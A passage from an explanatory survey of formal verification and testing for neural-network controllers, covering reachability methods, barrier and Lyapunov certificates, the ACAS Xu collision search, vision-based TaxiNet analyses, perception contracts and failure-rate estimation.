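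The shape used to store the set causes a further error, known as wrapping. If a square set of states turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If each box replaces the set before the next turn, then after eight turns the true set is back where it started, but the stored box has 256 times its area.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces the first kind of error by joining all the time steps into one large graph. Its tool, CLIPPER, carries linear bounds back through this graph to the starting state, as CROWN does through the layers of a network. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a unit, split a range of starting states, or split a range of states partway through the run. Splitting states partway through, which has no counterpart when verifying a network alone, gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter than splitting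 only the starting states.

On 12 tasks from a 2025 competition for tools that verify systems controlled by neural networks, CLIPPER solved ten, CORA eight and immrax seven. For four of CLIPPER's ten, the specification is false and the tool only had to compute the reachable sets, so CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that might be true. It handled a 12-dimensional airplane model over 20 time steps in 15 seconds, but none of the six tools compared could handle a 12-dimensional quadrotor over 50 steps or a four-dimensional spacecraft docking over 40. CLIPPER stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which causes wrapping, and CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, was faster on the three tasks in which the vehicle's heading rotates the set. All these results are for discrete-time versions of the systems.

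### Working backwards from the crash

A forward proof covers only the chosen starting states, and an inconclusive result does not show that any of them is dangerous. Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set and computes the states that lead into it. These states form the failure region, expressed in physical units such as gap and speed. The backward reachable *tube* contains every state from which the system enters the unsafe set at any time up to the time limit. Some authors use "backward reachable set" only for states from which the system is in the unsafe set exactly at the time limit.

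*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the states that *may* reach a set under gusts or other disturbances from those that *must* reach it. If only some gusts would blow a drone into a wall, its state belongs to the first group but not the second. A safety proof has to exclude every state that may lead to a crash, so it needs an over-approximation of the first group. A proof that the drone reaches its landing pad needs an under-approximation of the states that must get there.

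Each backward step requires computing a preimage of the network and reversing the motion, so most earlier work assumed linear motion. FaBRIC computes both kinds of approximation for nonlinear motion and combines them with forward analysis.

### The value function and its equation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the boundary of the tube by computing a margin for every state. It starts with a function ℓ that is positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it. For the braking car, ℓ can be the gap. The value V(x, t) is the smallest ℓ between time t and the time limit T, starting from state x, when the controller keeps this minimum as high as possible against the disturbance that lowers it most. This is the margin of "always ℓ > 0" in signal temporal logic under that controller and disturbance. The tube is the set of states where V ≤ 0, and the failure boundary is where V =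 0.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the equation that V satisfies:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

Here u is the control, d is the disturbance and f is the rate at which the state changes. The gradient ∇V lists how quickly V changes with each state variable, so H is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. V cannot exceed ℓ, because V is the smallest value ℓ takes from the present onward. Wherever V is below ℓ, ℓ has yet to reach its minimum, and V stays constant along the run as long as the control and the disturbance are both optimal.

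The braking car is simple enough to check by hand. With no delay and no disturbance, V should be the distance left over after full braking, which is gap − v²/16. The gap changes at a rate of −v and the speed at a rate of −a, where the controller picks a deceleration a between 0 and 8. The gradient of V is (1, −v/8), so:

∇V · f = −v + v × a/8

This is largest at a = 8, where it equals zero. V also does not depend on time once the time limit is long enough for the car to stop, so the first term in the equation is zero. The second term is v²/16, which is never negative, so the smaller of the two is zero, as required.

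A solver works backwards from the time limit. At 20 m/s, the tube covers gaps of up to 16 m for a limit of one second and 24 m for two seconds. For limits of two and a half seconds or more, it covers gaps of up to 25 m, because the car has stopped by then.

This tube contains only the states from which *no* controller could save the car. To find the failures of a particular network, Lin and colleagues fix the controller, which removes the maximum over u, and treat errors in the car's estimate of its own state as another disturbance. Because the network can make H hard to compute exactly, they use a network verifier to bound the network's outputs at each state, and assume the worst output within those bounds. If the verifier bounds the deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s², the equation uses 6 m/s² and gives a boundary of 400/12 = 33 m at 20 m/s. The true boundary may be closer to 25 m, but the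 computed tube contains all the failures, provided the equation is solved accurately.

### More dimensions than a grid can hold

The standard solvers compute V on a grid. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) uses 101 points in each of three dimensions, about a million in all, for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. At the same resolution, a six-dimensional system would need about 10¹² points, and the 12-dimensional quadrotor would need about 10²⁴.

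DeepReach, a widely used alternative, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs V. Training picks random points, measures how much the two sides of the equation differ there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) shows that the choice of points matters a great deal. On a 40-dimensional test problem, training on uniformly random points produced a safe set that did not overlap the real one. Training instead on points from simulated runs steered by the current estimate of V produced an overlap of 98.8% of the two sets' combined area after 51 minutes on one GPU.

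The same method reached only 74% on a seven-dimensional model of a small race car, while an older, more elaborate method reached 96%. Park and Tu suspect that the car's equations are so sensitive at some speeds that the simulated runs became inaccurate. The percentages are also somewhat too high for all the methods, because a state counted as safe if the car survived a simulation in which the disturbance came from the learned V, and a faulty V may not give the worst disturbance.

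For safety, the direction of the error matters more than its size. If the learned V is too high, unsafe states appear safe, and ordinary training penalizes this no more than the opposite error. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson et al., 2026) trains networks on a slightly pessimistic version of the equation, shifted by ε. It proves that the exact solution of the shifted equation is never above the true V, and is below it by at most ε times the time remaining. For the braking car with ε = 0.5 m/s and two seconds to go, the boundary would move outwards by at most 1 m. On four systems with up to 13 dimensions, the networks mislabelled fewer unsafe states and led to fewer collisions than two earlier methods.

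The theorem applies to the exact solution, though, which a trained network only approximates. Givens and colleagues show that if the network never violates the original inequality by more than δ, raising the threshold for "unsafe" from zero to δ times the time limit restores the guarantee. But the bound δ must hold at every point, and sampling can only estimate it.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a limit on the network's error. They give the equation and the trained network to a solver that searches the whole continuous region for a point where the error is too large. If the solver finds one, they retrain the network around it and repeat the search. Once no such point exists, they obtain both an over-approximation and an under-approximation of the tube. Their worked example has two dimensions, position and velocity, while Park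 and Tu's 40-dimensional function has no proof of this kind.

### Certificates that need only one step

A certificate is a function of the state that must satisfy certain conditions. If these conditions hold for every step, they imply a property of runs of any length, so there is no need to compute reachable sets.

A Lyapunov function L proves that a system settles at a target state. It must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step. For the car that halves its offset x every second, L = x² works because its next value is x²/4. This proof covers every future step, whereas the forward calculation above stopped giving a useful bound on the car's position within ten steps.

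A barrier function B proves that a system stays out of an unsafe set. B must be zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step may take the system from a state where B ≤ 0 to one where B > 0. If the lane's edge is 1.5 m from the centre and the car starts within 1 m of the centre, B = |x| − 1 can serve as the barrier, where x is the car's offset from the centre. For the braking car, v²/16 − gap is a barrier, since full braking keeps it constant. This is the value function with its sign reversed, and *CN-CBF* (2026) uses this connection by training a barrier network to imitate a converged Hamilton-Jacobi value function.

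No general recipe produces these functions for a complicated system, so researchers often train a network to be the certificate. That network may be wrong too. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, check it by combining the controller π, the motion f and the certificate into a single function:

F(x) = L(x) − L(f(x, π(x)))

If F is positive throughout a region, L always decreases there. α,β-CROWN can check that F is positive by bounding it and splitting the region, as it does for a network alone.

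L cannot decrease at the target, so F is zero there and the check must allow a small tolerance. The proof therefore establishes little about the target's immediate neighbourhood. The choice of region also complicates the check. Suppose the car's next offset is x³, so offsets under 1 m shrink and larger ones grow. The certificate x² is valid for a car that starts within 0.9 m, but a check over the box from −2 to 2 m fails because the box includes offsets that grow. Li and colleagues keep the box, the only shape the verifier accepts, but require only that at each point L either is above a threshold (0.81 here) or decreases.

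A counterexample to a certificate shows that the particular function is not a valid certificate, but the controller may still be safe. Researchers usually add the counterexample to the training data and retrain the function, often adjusting the controller at the same time.

### Bak and Tran's search for collisions

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions under favourable conditions. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. These assumptions make a proof weaker but a counterexample stronger, because noise or a slow pilot could not have caused the collision.

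Bak and Tran changed the system by adding a step that rounds the state before the network receives it, at first to 500 feet in position, 100 ft/s in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. All the states in one cell of this grid then produce the same input, so running the network once shows what it does throughout the cell, without any analysis of its layers. This works for a network of any size or type, but only if it has few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of cells.

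The search starts from the unsafe states, those within 500 feet at the same altitude. By symmetry, the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. Bak and Tran divided the unsafe states into:

4 positions × 11 own speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 kinds of vertical motion = 1,267,200 partitions

For each partition, the algorithm computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This step is exact because the motion over one second is linear under a fixed advisory. The algorithm then runs the networks on every cell that overlaps the earlier set and keeps only the cells in which they issue that advisory. It repeats both steps until no cells remain, which clears the partition, or until it reaches a state more than 60,760 feet from the intruder. Such a state is outside the system's range, so the algorithm has found a complete path from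 a legitimate start to a collision.

The algorithm is sound because it would report any path to a collision in the rounded system. The last state of such a path would lie in one of the partitions, because they cover all the unsafe states. The state one second earlier would lie in the computed set, in a cell where the network issues the right advisory, so the algorithm would keep it. The same holds for every earlier second, so the algorithm would reach the start of the path and report it. If it reports nothing for any partition, the rounded system has no such path.

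A collision in the rounded system might not happen in the original, so Bak and Tran replay each one without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, they halve the grid spacing and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real collision in the original.

Within about a minute, the search found collisions that also occurred in the original system. In one, the own aircraft had already cleared the intruder's path when the network issued a turn advisory, and about a minute later the two aircraft were 254 feet apart. They would not have come so close without the system. This encounter is unusual, with the own aircraft flying at 114 ft/s and the intruder at 1,100 ft/s, close to the speed of sound. Another failure, with an intruder at only 390 ft/s, probably has a simpler cause. As the intruder passes directly behind the own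 aircraft, its angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and at that moment the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right".

Many of the failures involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 ft/s, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, over 3.7 million cases, on a server with 128 virtual processors. The minimum speed could not be much lower, because they found a collision in the original system at 964 ft/s.

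They also tested how well random simulation would have done, with 100 batches of 1.5 million runs for each kind of vertical motion:

| Vertical motion | Failures per batch | Fastest own aircraft in a random failure (ft/s) | Fastest found by backward search (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the same altitude | 17.07 | 452 | 882 |
| Altitude difference closing | 0.07 | 343 | 964 |

In the second row, a tester who ran a single batch would have had about a 93% chance of seeing no collision. Even 150 million runs produced no collisions near the highest speeds at which the networks fail.

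An earlier team took 227 processor-hours to prove, using forward analysis, that Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, is safe at one fixed speed for each aircraft. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds, or at most about two processor-hours on their server. But the earlier method can allow for sensor error and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's method leaves out.

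The failures and the proof do not apply to the collision-avoidance system that aircraft carry, because the networks are compressed versions of an early prototype, made for research. The proof also covers only the rounded version of these networks, and the original version could still fail at speeds where the rounded version is safe. Engineers could solve this second problem by building the rounding into the aircraft, usually with a small loss in performance.

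Sensor noise and a manoeuvring intruder are harder to include in the verification. No system can guarantee safety against every manoeuvre, because a faster intruder can force a collision.

The proof could also miss collisions because it checks for them only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 ft/s each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet in that second, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say the analysis could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the sets it starts from, which would make it more cautious.

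## What changes when the network sees the world through a camera?

Bak and Tran's networks take distances, angles and speeds as input, and the equations of motion supply these directly. A network that steers by camera takes pixels instead, and no equation can compute those pixels from the state of the world. The backward search from a collision therefore fails at its first step, because an algorithm can work out where the aircraft was a second earlier but not what its camera recorded there.

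In a vision-based closed loop, the camera turns the state of the world into an image, the network turns the image into an estimate of the state, the controller turns the estimate into a command, and the command changes the state. Engineers have equations for the controller and the motion, and they have the network's weights, but they have no comparable model of the camera. The same state can produce countless images, depending on the sun, the road surface, the paint on the car ahead and the dirt on the lens.

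Proving safety over every possible image does not help, because some arrangement of pixels will make almost any network produce almost any output, and the proof would have to assume that the network always gives the most harmful one. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys better methods. They differ mainly in whether they replace the camera with a simulator, a geometric formula, a table of error rates or a second neural network.

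### A perfect detector and a useless one

For emergency braking, Dreossi and colleagues put off the question of images for as long as possible. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Replace the detector with one that is always right, and compute the starting conditions from which the car stays safe.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and compute them again.
3. Take the conditions that are safe with the perfect detector but not with the useless one, which form the region of uncertainty.
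4. Search the images that belong to this region for ones that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the whole car, with the real network, on those conditions and images, and keep the runs that violate the specification.

Suppose the braking car from earlier also has a radar that reliably detects obstacles within 30 m. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop, so it stops in time even if the camera never detects anything. The region of uncertainty is empty at that speed, and nobody has to examine the network. At 30 m/s the car needs 56.25 m, so the radar alone detects the obstacle too late. A perfect camera would still prevent a crash from any gap above 56.25 m, so all of those gaps are uncertain. The region stops being empty at about 22 m/s, where the stopping distance reaches 30 m.

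Dreossi and colleagues studied a simulated car that divides detection in the same way, with radar covering the last 30 m and an image classifier covering anything farther away. The car approaches a stationary car at speeds of up to 40 mph, starting up to 60 m away. The specification is that the distance between them always stays above zero.

To search the images, they pasted a car onto a picture of a desert road and varied three things: its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran the classifier on 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between the results to get a rough map of where it fails. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the map agreed with the network on 91% of 300 random test pictures. It showed that AlexNet tends to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the lanes. They then simulated dark pictures of this kind:

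| Speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Position of the car ahead | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | Middle | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | Middle | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | Right | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | Middle | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | Left | 12.41 |

A negative margin here means that the simulated car drove through the car ahead. Moving the other car to one side was enough to prevent the crash. Some misclassifications were harmless. For example, Inception-v3, a newer classifier, missed a car less than 5 m away, but at that distance the braking relies on the radar.

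These crashes are counterexamples for the simulated system only, and Dreossi and colleagues do not expect to prove such systems correct. They suggest that the same split could support a proof if a verifier handled both extreme detectors and some method covered the whole region of uncertainty. Also, a detector that is always wrong is the worst case only if a correct detection never makes things worse. That is plausible with one stationary car ahead, where every error is a miss. In traffic, a detector that alternates between right and wrong might cause a crash that would not happen if it detected nothing.

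### TaxiNet in a flight simulator

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A camera on the right wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A simple controller converts the two estimates into a steering command. Several teams have analysed TaxiNet, but with different versions of the network and different requirements, so their figures are not directly comparable.

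Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested whether it did with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures among conditions people can name. They varied the aircraft's position across and along the runway, its heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. For each combination, the flight simulator X-Plane generated the camera images while TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m off the line, they gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 m and required it to stay there afterwards.

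TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The Berkeley members of the team did not know what images Boeing had used for training, so they looked for causes by plotting the margin against each condition. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off between 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. Its erratic behaviour on clear afternoons was harder to explain, because the images were bright. The team suspected the aircraft's shadow, which enters the picture after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared.

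They also repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then passed, so the controller was not at fault. Retraining on the same number of images, drawn from a wider range of conditions, helped a great deal:

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
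| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

The best-performing version still failed at the intersection. All these percentages depend on X-Plane's rendering and on the chosen mix of conditions, such as rain in a third of the runs.

Random runs estimate how often the system fails but don't show which starting states lead to failure. Chakraborty and Bansal computed those states for a looser requirement, that the aircraft stay within 10 m of the centreline, which keeps it on the runway. They used a grid-based Hamilton-Jacobi solver, which needs to know how the state changes only at the grid points. They therefore placed the simulated aircraft at each point, had X-Plane draw the image, ran the network on it and recorded the steering command. The solver could then use the recorded commands without any more images. The analysis took 6.5 hours. Simulating a full run from every grid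 point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, because each run needs new images at every step.

They compared this failure region with the one for a network that always reports the true state, much as Dreossi's team used a perfect detector. The extra failures were more common to the right of the centreline, where the camera on the right wing has less of the runway in view. Another group of failures began about 110 m along the runway, where the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. Covering the marking with a runway-coloured patch in the image prevented this failure, as did darkness, which hid the marking. A random search took 145 simulations on average to find this failure once.

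The map is not a proof, because the network could behave differently between grid points. It also covers only one time of day. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) replaced the grid with a learned value function that also takes three times of day and two kinds of sky as inputs. They trained a separate function for each of five runways, after a single function for all five proved unstable. The aircraft's shadow had caused many of the failures in the VerifAI study, but it made little difference on the runway they describe in detail, perhaps because their network works on a shrunken, averaged image. Whatever the reason, a failure region found for one version of a network cannot be carried over to the next.

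### A second network in the camera's place

A verifier can't analyse X-Plane, but it can analyse another neural network. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) therefore trained one to imitate the camera. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two free numbers that represent everything else, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. It produces a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, the input size for this version of TaxiNet. They trained the generator against a second network, which was trained to distinguish its images from X-Plane's, and then trained a smaller copy of the generator that a verifier could handle.

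Connecting the generator's output to TaxiNet's input gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angles the combined network could produce, over every state in the cell and every value of the two free numbers. They then used the equations of motion to find the cells the aircraft might reach next. A cell counts as possibly unsafe if it lies off the runway or may lead to a possibly unsafe cell. All other cells are safe, because the steering ranges are over-approximations.

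The analysis proved that an aircraft never leaves the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a fairly small heading error. If the heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably have no time to turn.

The theorem covers only images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two free numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator produced strange artefacts near the extremes. The generator's 10,000 training images came from a 200 m stretch that starts about 300 m along the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal used the same runway and found the misleading side marking at 110 m. If both teams measured from the same end, the marking was not in the training images, and the proof does not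 rule out the failure the marking causes.

### A table of measured errors

It is also possible to replace the camera and the network together. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran a larger version of TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its errors. Their requirements were that the aircraft never stray more than 8 m from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. They sorted positions into five classes and headings into three. For headings, the counts give these probabilities:

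| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The aircraft's motion then becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and the standard program PRISM computes the chance that the aircraft ever breaks a requirement. For example, an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight has a 27% chance of turning right at the first step, mostly because the network often reports that it points left. This turn leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. If the network again reports "left" and also places the aircraft on the line, the controller turns right once more. The chance of this second wrong turn is 3.7%, so the whole path has about a 1% probability. The model counts the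 path as a violation of the 35-degree limit because its three headings are too few to separate two gentle turns from two sharp ones.

Since the network's size no longer matters, PRISM can analyse 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. But the probabilities are only estimates from a sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues could compute confidence intervals for at most four steps within a two-hour limit.

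They then added a guard that inspects the network's internal values and rejects images on which it is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images passed, and the network's heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76% on those images. When the guard rejects an image, the aircraft takes another, and the aircraft stops after ten rejections in a row. The computed probability of breaking each requirement fell.

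All these results assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. The model also draws an independent error at every step, which is implausible for a camera. With independent images, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about one in 30 million. But if the guard rejects an image because of a shadow, the next nine will contain the same shadow. Wrong turns should cluster for the same reason, so the model may understate how often they come in pairs.

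### Which errors are harmless?

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves the camera and the network out of the analysis. It lets the estimates take any value and computes which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft within the same two limits. The result is the weakest assumption, meaning that it rules out no more than safety requires. Seshia and colleagues had proposed deriving assumptions about the environment in this way.

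When the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, only three of the nine possible estimates are safe in this model: the true state, far right but pointing straight, and on the line but pointing right. Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left. A network can therefore meet this specification without being accurate, which makes the specification a more sensible target for training and testing than the exact position.

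The assumption is small enough to use as a monitor on a moving aircraft. With three classes of position it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and the aircraft. With 101 classes it has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that proving the camera and network always satisfy the assumption is infeasible, so the monitor has to catch violations as they happen. Checking with PRISM showed that, in the model, the aircraft with the monitor never breaks either limit.

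That guarantee holds for any camera and any weather, which no other TaxiNet result can match, but it depends heavily on the model of the aircraft. The monitor receives only the estimates, not the true position. It works here because the aircraft starts from a known state and each command moves it in a fixed way, so the sequence of commands determines where it is. With wind or a slipping tyre, that would no longer be true. The monitor will also have to intervene eventually, because the chance of a violation approaches 100% the longer the aircraft taxis, though more slowly for an accurate network than for a poor one.

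### Contracts, proofs and tests together

By 2025 this idea had developed into what Mitra and colleagues call perception contracts. A contract relates the true state to the estimates that the network may give for it. The simplest contract limits the error to a fixed amount, but the limit can also vary with the state, for example by shrinking as an aircraft nears the runway. Engineers fit the contract to measured errors, then use ordinary tools for control systems to prove that the system is safe with any network that satisfies the contract. If the proof fails, they narrow the range of conditions and try again. For automated landing, they have used this procedure to find the ranges of daylight and sun angle within which a vision-based system is safe, provided that the contract holds.

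A network verifier can't check the contract itself, because the contract refers to the true state behind an image and the verifier has only the pixels.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines proofs, tests and assumptions in one argument. An engineer splits the system into components and writes a contract for each. Every piece of evidence gives a lower limit p on the probability that a contract holds, with some confidence c. For a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, p is 1. For simulated runs, it is a statistical limit. The engineer may also assume a figure, perhaps from a manufacturer's data sheet. When safety needs two contracts at once, ScenicProver combines them as:

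p = p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁ × c₂

This adds up the two chances of failure, so limits of 0.99 and 0.97 give 0.96.

Vin and colleagues' emergency-braking example takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The tool assumes that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. It assumes nothing about the camera. If the radar and laser readings are both within the permitted error, the median is too, whatever the camera's reading. A proof of this covers 35% of the conditions, so all the simulation time can go to the other 65%. After eight hours, Vin and colleagues could state with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system for eight hours gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes.

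In another example, a drone flies along a wall in wind. The proofs cover 53% of the conditions, and after eight hours the lower limit on the success rate rises from 99.61% to 99.81%, so the highest possible failure rate falls from 0.39% to 0.19%. This is about the expected gain, since the tests have to cover only the other 47% of the conditions and the maximum failure rate falls to roughly 47% of its former value. By the same arithmetic, lowering that maximum from 0.39% to one in a billion would require proofs that cover all but about one condition in four million.

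Writing the proofs may soon stop being the obstacle. The braking proofs took a lot of manual work, but the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks each proof, so Lean rejects the AI's mistakes before they can lead to a false guarantee.

However, neither example contains a network that reads images. The braking car's "camera" is the true distance plus a little random noise, and the drone's visual sensor is its true position plus simulated errors. ScenicProver can test a real vision network as a black box, but these figures don't show how well that would work. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

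### The objection to stand-in cameras

Chakraborty and Bansal object that failures found with a stand-in for the camera are only as accurate as the stand-in. The objection is more serious for proofs. Engineers can replay a suspected failure in a better simulator or on a runway, so a false one only wastes time, but they can't check a proof this way. If the real camera produces an image that the generator can't produce, the theorem doesn't apply to that image, and engineers can't detect the omission from the proof. The generator, which is used only for verification, is also a trained network, so the safety argument now depends on two learned components.

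One can measure how good the stand-in is. For each training image, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator could draw, counting a change of one pixel from white to black as a distance of 1. The measure revealed that another generator could not draw the dashes of the centreline. But it can only compare the generator with images that someone has collected. If none of them shows an intersection, the measure will not detect that a generator never draws one. A small distance also does not ensure that TaxiNet treats the two images alike. Verifying every image within a set distance of a generated one would fix this second problem, and Katz and colleagues name it as future work.

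Every proof needs a model, and Bak and Tran's model assumed perfect sensors, but some models are easier to check than others. An engineer can measure a car's braking on wet and dry roads and add a safety margin. Nobody knows how to put a limit on the images a camera could capture of a runway, and TaxiNet's failures came from details that a modeller could easily have left out, such as a shadow and a painted strip.

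The best reply seems to be to replace the camera model with a contract. The proof then covers the controller and the motion, and the only claim left about the camera is that the network's errors stay within the stated limits. Engineers can test this claim on real images whose true positions are known, which Mitra and colleagues consider expensive but feasible on an instrumented test site. The guarantee is only as strong as that test. Even if a thousand independent images produce no violation, the 3/n limit allows about three violations in every 17 minutes of taxiing at one image a second.

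## What can be established when proof is out of reach?

No verifier can prove a perception contract, so engineers have to test it, and the same is true of most complete vehicles. Testers often have to treat a driving system as a black box. They can set the conditions, run a simulation and compute the margin, but they can't analyse the system's internal workings. With these runs they can find a failure, estimate how often the system fails, map where it fails, or bound its failure rate with a stated confidence.

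### Searching for one failure

A falsification program tries to minimize the margin. It simulates a run, computes the margin, changes the conditions in a way that seems likely to lower it, and repeats until the margin is negative. For the braking car at 20 m/s with a half-second delay, gaps of 60, 50 and 40 m give margins of 25, 15 and 5 m, so the program would next try a gap below 35 m. The program has little information to guide its next choice when small changes in the conditions leave the margin unchanged. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, expected this difficulty with a rule that a gearbox must stay in each gear for at least 2.5 seconds, because gears change in whole steps.

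The run with the lowest margin may also be one that hardly ever happens. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a crash is almost always possible in traffic, since an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment. They therefore search for the *likeliest* failure. If x₀, x₁ and so on are the disturbances at each step, such as gusts or sensor errors, the task is to maximize

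p(x₀) × p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …

over all runs that end in failure. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. The program chooses the disturbances. At each step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and at the end it receives a fixed bonus for a failure or a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the run with the highest total is the likeliest failure. For example, three disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each cost 6.9 points, while a single one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 costs 9.2. The program prefers the first route to a crash, which is ten times as likely.

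Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The software was a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't read, so their search picked seeds for the simulator's random-number generator and replayed them to return to an earlier point in a run. They reported the most probable near-collisions to the developers. A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which only the new one fails, which would also be a useful check after retraining a network.

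Some failures occur only when two rare things coincide. If a crash requires a traffic situation that occurs once in 1,000 times and, within it, a sequence of events that also occurs once in 1,000 times, a program that samples first one and then the other will take about a million runs to find it. Khandait and colleagues train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate the situation and the sequence together. They then guide it towards samples for which a second network predicts a low margin. Only selected candidates go to the simulator, which computes the actual outcome, so an inaccurate model can waste runs but can't produce a false counterexample. On standard benchmarks, when limited to 34 to 46 simulations, the method was competitive with or better than an established tool.

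If the search uses up its budget without finding a failure, it has proved nothing. A thousand random runs without a failure would at least support the 3/n limit, but a thousand guided runs don't, because the program chose them instead of sampling from the conditions in use.

### Estimating how often a system fails

Plain sampling draws conditions as they occur in use and counts the failures. If the failure probability is p, n runs produce about np failures, and that count typically varies by about √(np). Estimating p to within about 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100/p runs. For a failure that happens once in a million runs, that is 100 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule as 10^(r+2) runs for a probability of 10^−r.

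Importance sampling needs far fewer. The program draws conditions from a different distribution q, in which failures are common, and corrects for this with a weight on each run:

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't, p(xᵢ) is how often its conditions occur in use, and q(xᵢ) is how often the program draws them.

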